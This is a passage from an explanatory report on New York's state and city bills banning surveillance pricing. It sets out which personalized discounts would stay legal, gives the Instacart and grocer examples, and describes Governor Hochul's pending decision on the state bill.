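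Version B permits what it calls *bona fide custom discounts*, which are genuine reductions for particular customers. The company has to offer the discount to everyone who meets its disclosed conditions. It can use membership in a loyalty program, purchases from the same company, or facts that the customer has provided about herself, such as being a veteran. These rules give a mixed answer on the offers in dispute:

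| Offer | Under the bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Birthday discount | Legal if the customer provided her date of birth |
| Senior discount applied automatically | Legal if the customer provided her age and the store tells her about the discount |
| "We miss you" coupon for a former customer | Legal if it uses only her purchases from that company |
| "Just for you" coupon for products a family often buys | Legal on the same condition |
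| Better discounts for members who spend more | Legal if the company discloses the levels |
| 10% off an item left in an online cart | Illegal if only people who left it there get the discount |

The two sides largely agree about how the bill treats the last offer. According to Campbell, James's office told lawmakers in a memo that the bill would allow "just for you" coupons but not a discount to persuade a shopper to buy an item in her cart. The exception for purchase history does not cover that item because she has not bought it yet. The store could still cut the item's price for everyone.

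The Business Council is therefore right that the bill would ban some discounts for particular customers, and James's office is right that most ordinary loyalty offers could continue. Neither side's public message makes this clear. Chelsea Lemon, a director at the Business Council, said the legislature was banning discounts. Torres, the bill's Assembly sponsor, called that "not true" and said companies could not find a customer's "max price, then throw a 'discount' on it."

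The hardest cases are discounts that software calculates separately for each person. Suppose a store offers one customer 40 cents off coffee and another 90 cents, because it predicts the second needs more persuading. That would be illegal unless the store followed a disclosed rule, such as an extra 50 cents for anyone who has not bought coffee there in 60 days, and gave the same amount to everyone who qualified.

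Mike Durant, who heads a trade group for New York grocers, said its members would stop offering loyalty programs because the bill was unclear. The bill does not require them to stop, but a grocer facing fines of up to $20,000 per violation might decide that a complicated program is not worth the risk.

Instacart would face stricter limits than a grocer selling through its own website. The bill treats Instacart's app as an *online marketplace*, where a discount can generally depend only on the customer's past purchases from the seller offering it. If a customer often buys crackers from one supermarket on the app, Instacart could use that history for a discount at the same supermarket, but not at a competing one. Version B adds an exception for a one-time discount to attract new customers to a seller.

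These limits would also affect brands' offers on Instacart. A cracker maker could not aim a coupon at people who had bought a rival brand from several stores on the app, unless the coupon fit another exception. A Caper Cart offer based on both a shopper's purchase history and her position in the store would probably be illegal too, because the company may not combine purchase history with other personal data. Offers based on the weather could continue because they do not use personal data.

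Consumer Reports has the opposite complaint, that the exceptions give companies too much room to profile people by what they buy. A grocer could list eggs at $4.79 and give 80 cents off to everyone who has not bought them there in 60 days. Its most loyal egg buyers would pay the most, the result critics of personalized pricing object to. The grocer would have to disclose that it uses purchase history. But version B dropped a general requirement to disclose the conditions for every custom discount before offering it, so it is unclear how much detail shoppers would get.

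The bill makes it harder to disguise a price increase as a discount. A discount must be measured against a *reference price*, which the store must have openly offered to the public for "a reasonably substantial and recent period of time." A store could not raise the price of eggs in the morning and hand out coupons that afternoon, but it could still raise the price for everyone, keep it there long enough to qualify, and then give most customers a coupon.

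### New York City's bill

The New York City Council passed its own ban on November 12, 2026, by 44 votes to 5. Speaker Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, rejected objections from companies such as Uber, according to Tissera (2026) in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. The bill allows loyalty programs, buy-one-get-one-free deals, and discounts for groups such as veterans and students, if they are legitimate and transparent.

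Smalley describes the city bill as a ban on using customers' personal data to charge them different prices for the same product. On that description, the bill, like the state bill, probably does not cover random tests. The council supported its case with a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley notes that there is little public evidence of how widely companies use surveillance pricing.

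The city bill had not yet become law when Smalley reported on it the next day, but Mayor Zohran Mamdani had welcomed its passage. The city bill would matter most if the governor vetoed the state bill, because the city's roughly eight million residents would still have some protection. Gedye, the Consumer Reports analyst, expects that some companies would change their prices nationwide rather than run a separate system for the city.

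Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans, Smalley reports, and Seattle's became law in October 2026.

### The governor's decision

Governor Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to act on the One Fair Price Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor. *Talks underway about possible changes to surveillance pricing bill* (Bullard, 2026) reported discussions of possible changes less than two weeks after the bill passed. On November 18, the Business Council launched a six-figure campaign against the state bill and the city measure. The next day, Clark reported that Hochul was still deciding. James's communications director, Alexis Richards, responded that voters had just "delivered a mandate for affordability."

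Hochul finished acting on 61 other bills on November 23, signing 40 and vetoing 21, as Clark reported in *Full list* (2026). One vetoed bill would have required a generative AI system to warn users that its answers might be wrong. That veto is weak evidence of what she will do about pricing, since her own administration proposed the Disclosure Act.

In the latest news, Bolt reported on December 1 that the Business Council was urging Hochul to veto the bill, which implies that she had not yet decided. She does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by December 5.

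The governor could also sign the bill under a *chapter amendment*, an agreement in which lawmakers commit to passing specific revisions the following year. Clark reports that the governor negotiated at least five in the November batch. Smalley says advocates fear the governor could use this process to weaken the pricing bill "unilaterally," but lawmakers have to agree to the revisions. Business groups could use the negotiations to seek permission for cart discounts, while Garofalo wants the right to sue restored.

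If Hochul signed the bill on the last day, the ban would take effect on June 29, 2027, unless lawmakers changed the date. Until then, companies would still have to post the Disclosure Act's notice beside personalized prices. The ban would not apply to the price tests that Instacart ended in December 2025.
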